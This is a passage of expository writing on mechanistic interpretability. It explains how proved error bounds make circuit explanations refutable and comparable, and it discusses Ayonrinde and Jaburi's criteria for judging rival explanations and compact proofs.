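Even a bound too loose to answer any practical question can improve on a claim without one, because it makes the claim easier to refute. Suppose a claim about a circuit allows an error of ε = 5 in each score. It determines the network's choice only when the top score leads by more than 10, which may never happen. Yet a single prompt where the error is 5.1 refutes it, whereas someone who claims only that "this circuit closes quotation marks" could dismiss the same prompt as an exception. A claim about a disagreement rate is harder to refute, because one failure is compatible with any rate above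 zero, so showing that the rate is too high takes a sample of prompts.

Bounds also let researchers compare rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two published accounts of how networks learn the same algorithmic task, which seemed valid separately but contradicted each other. They argue that researchers need agreed criteria for such cases, including simplicity and being hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. They rate compact proofs highly because this method, which Jaburi has also worked on, scores any explanation by the tightness of its guarantee and the length of its proof.

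Comparing two explanations by their proved error bounds is fair only if both claims use the same domain, distance, interventions and permitted maps. Even then, a large proved ε may reflect a crude proof of a good explanation. Searching for counterexamples helps, because the largest gap found is a lower limit on the true worst-case error. If one explanation has a proved ε of 0.5 and its rival has a known gap of 0.8, the first is closer to the network in the worst case. If the rival's largest known gap is 0.3, settling the comparison would take a tighter bound or an input with a larger gap.
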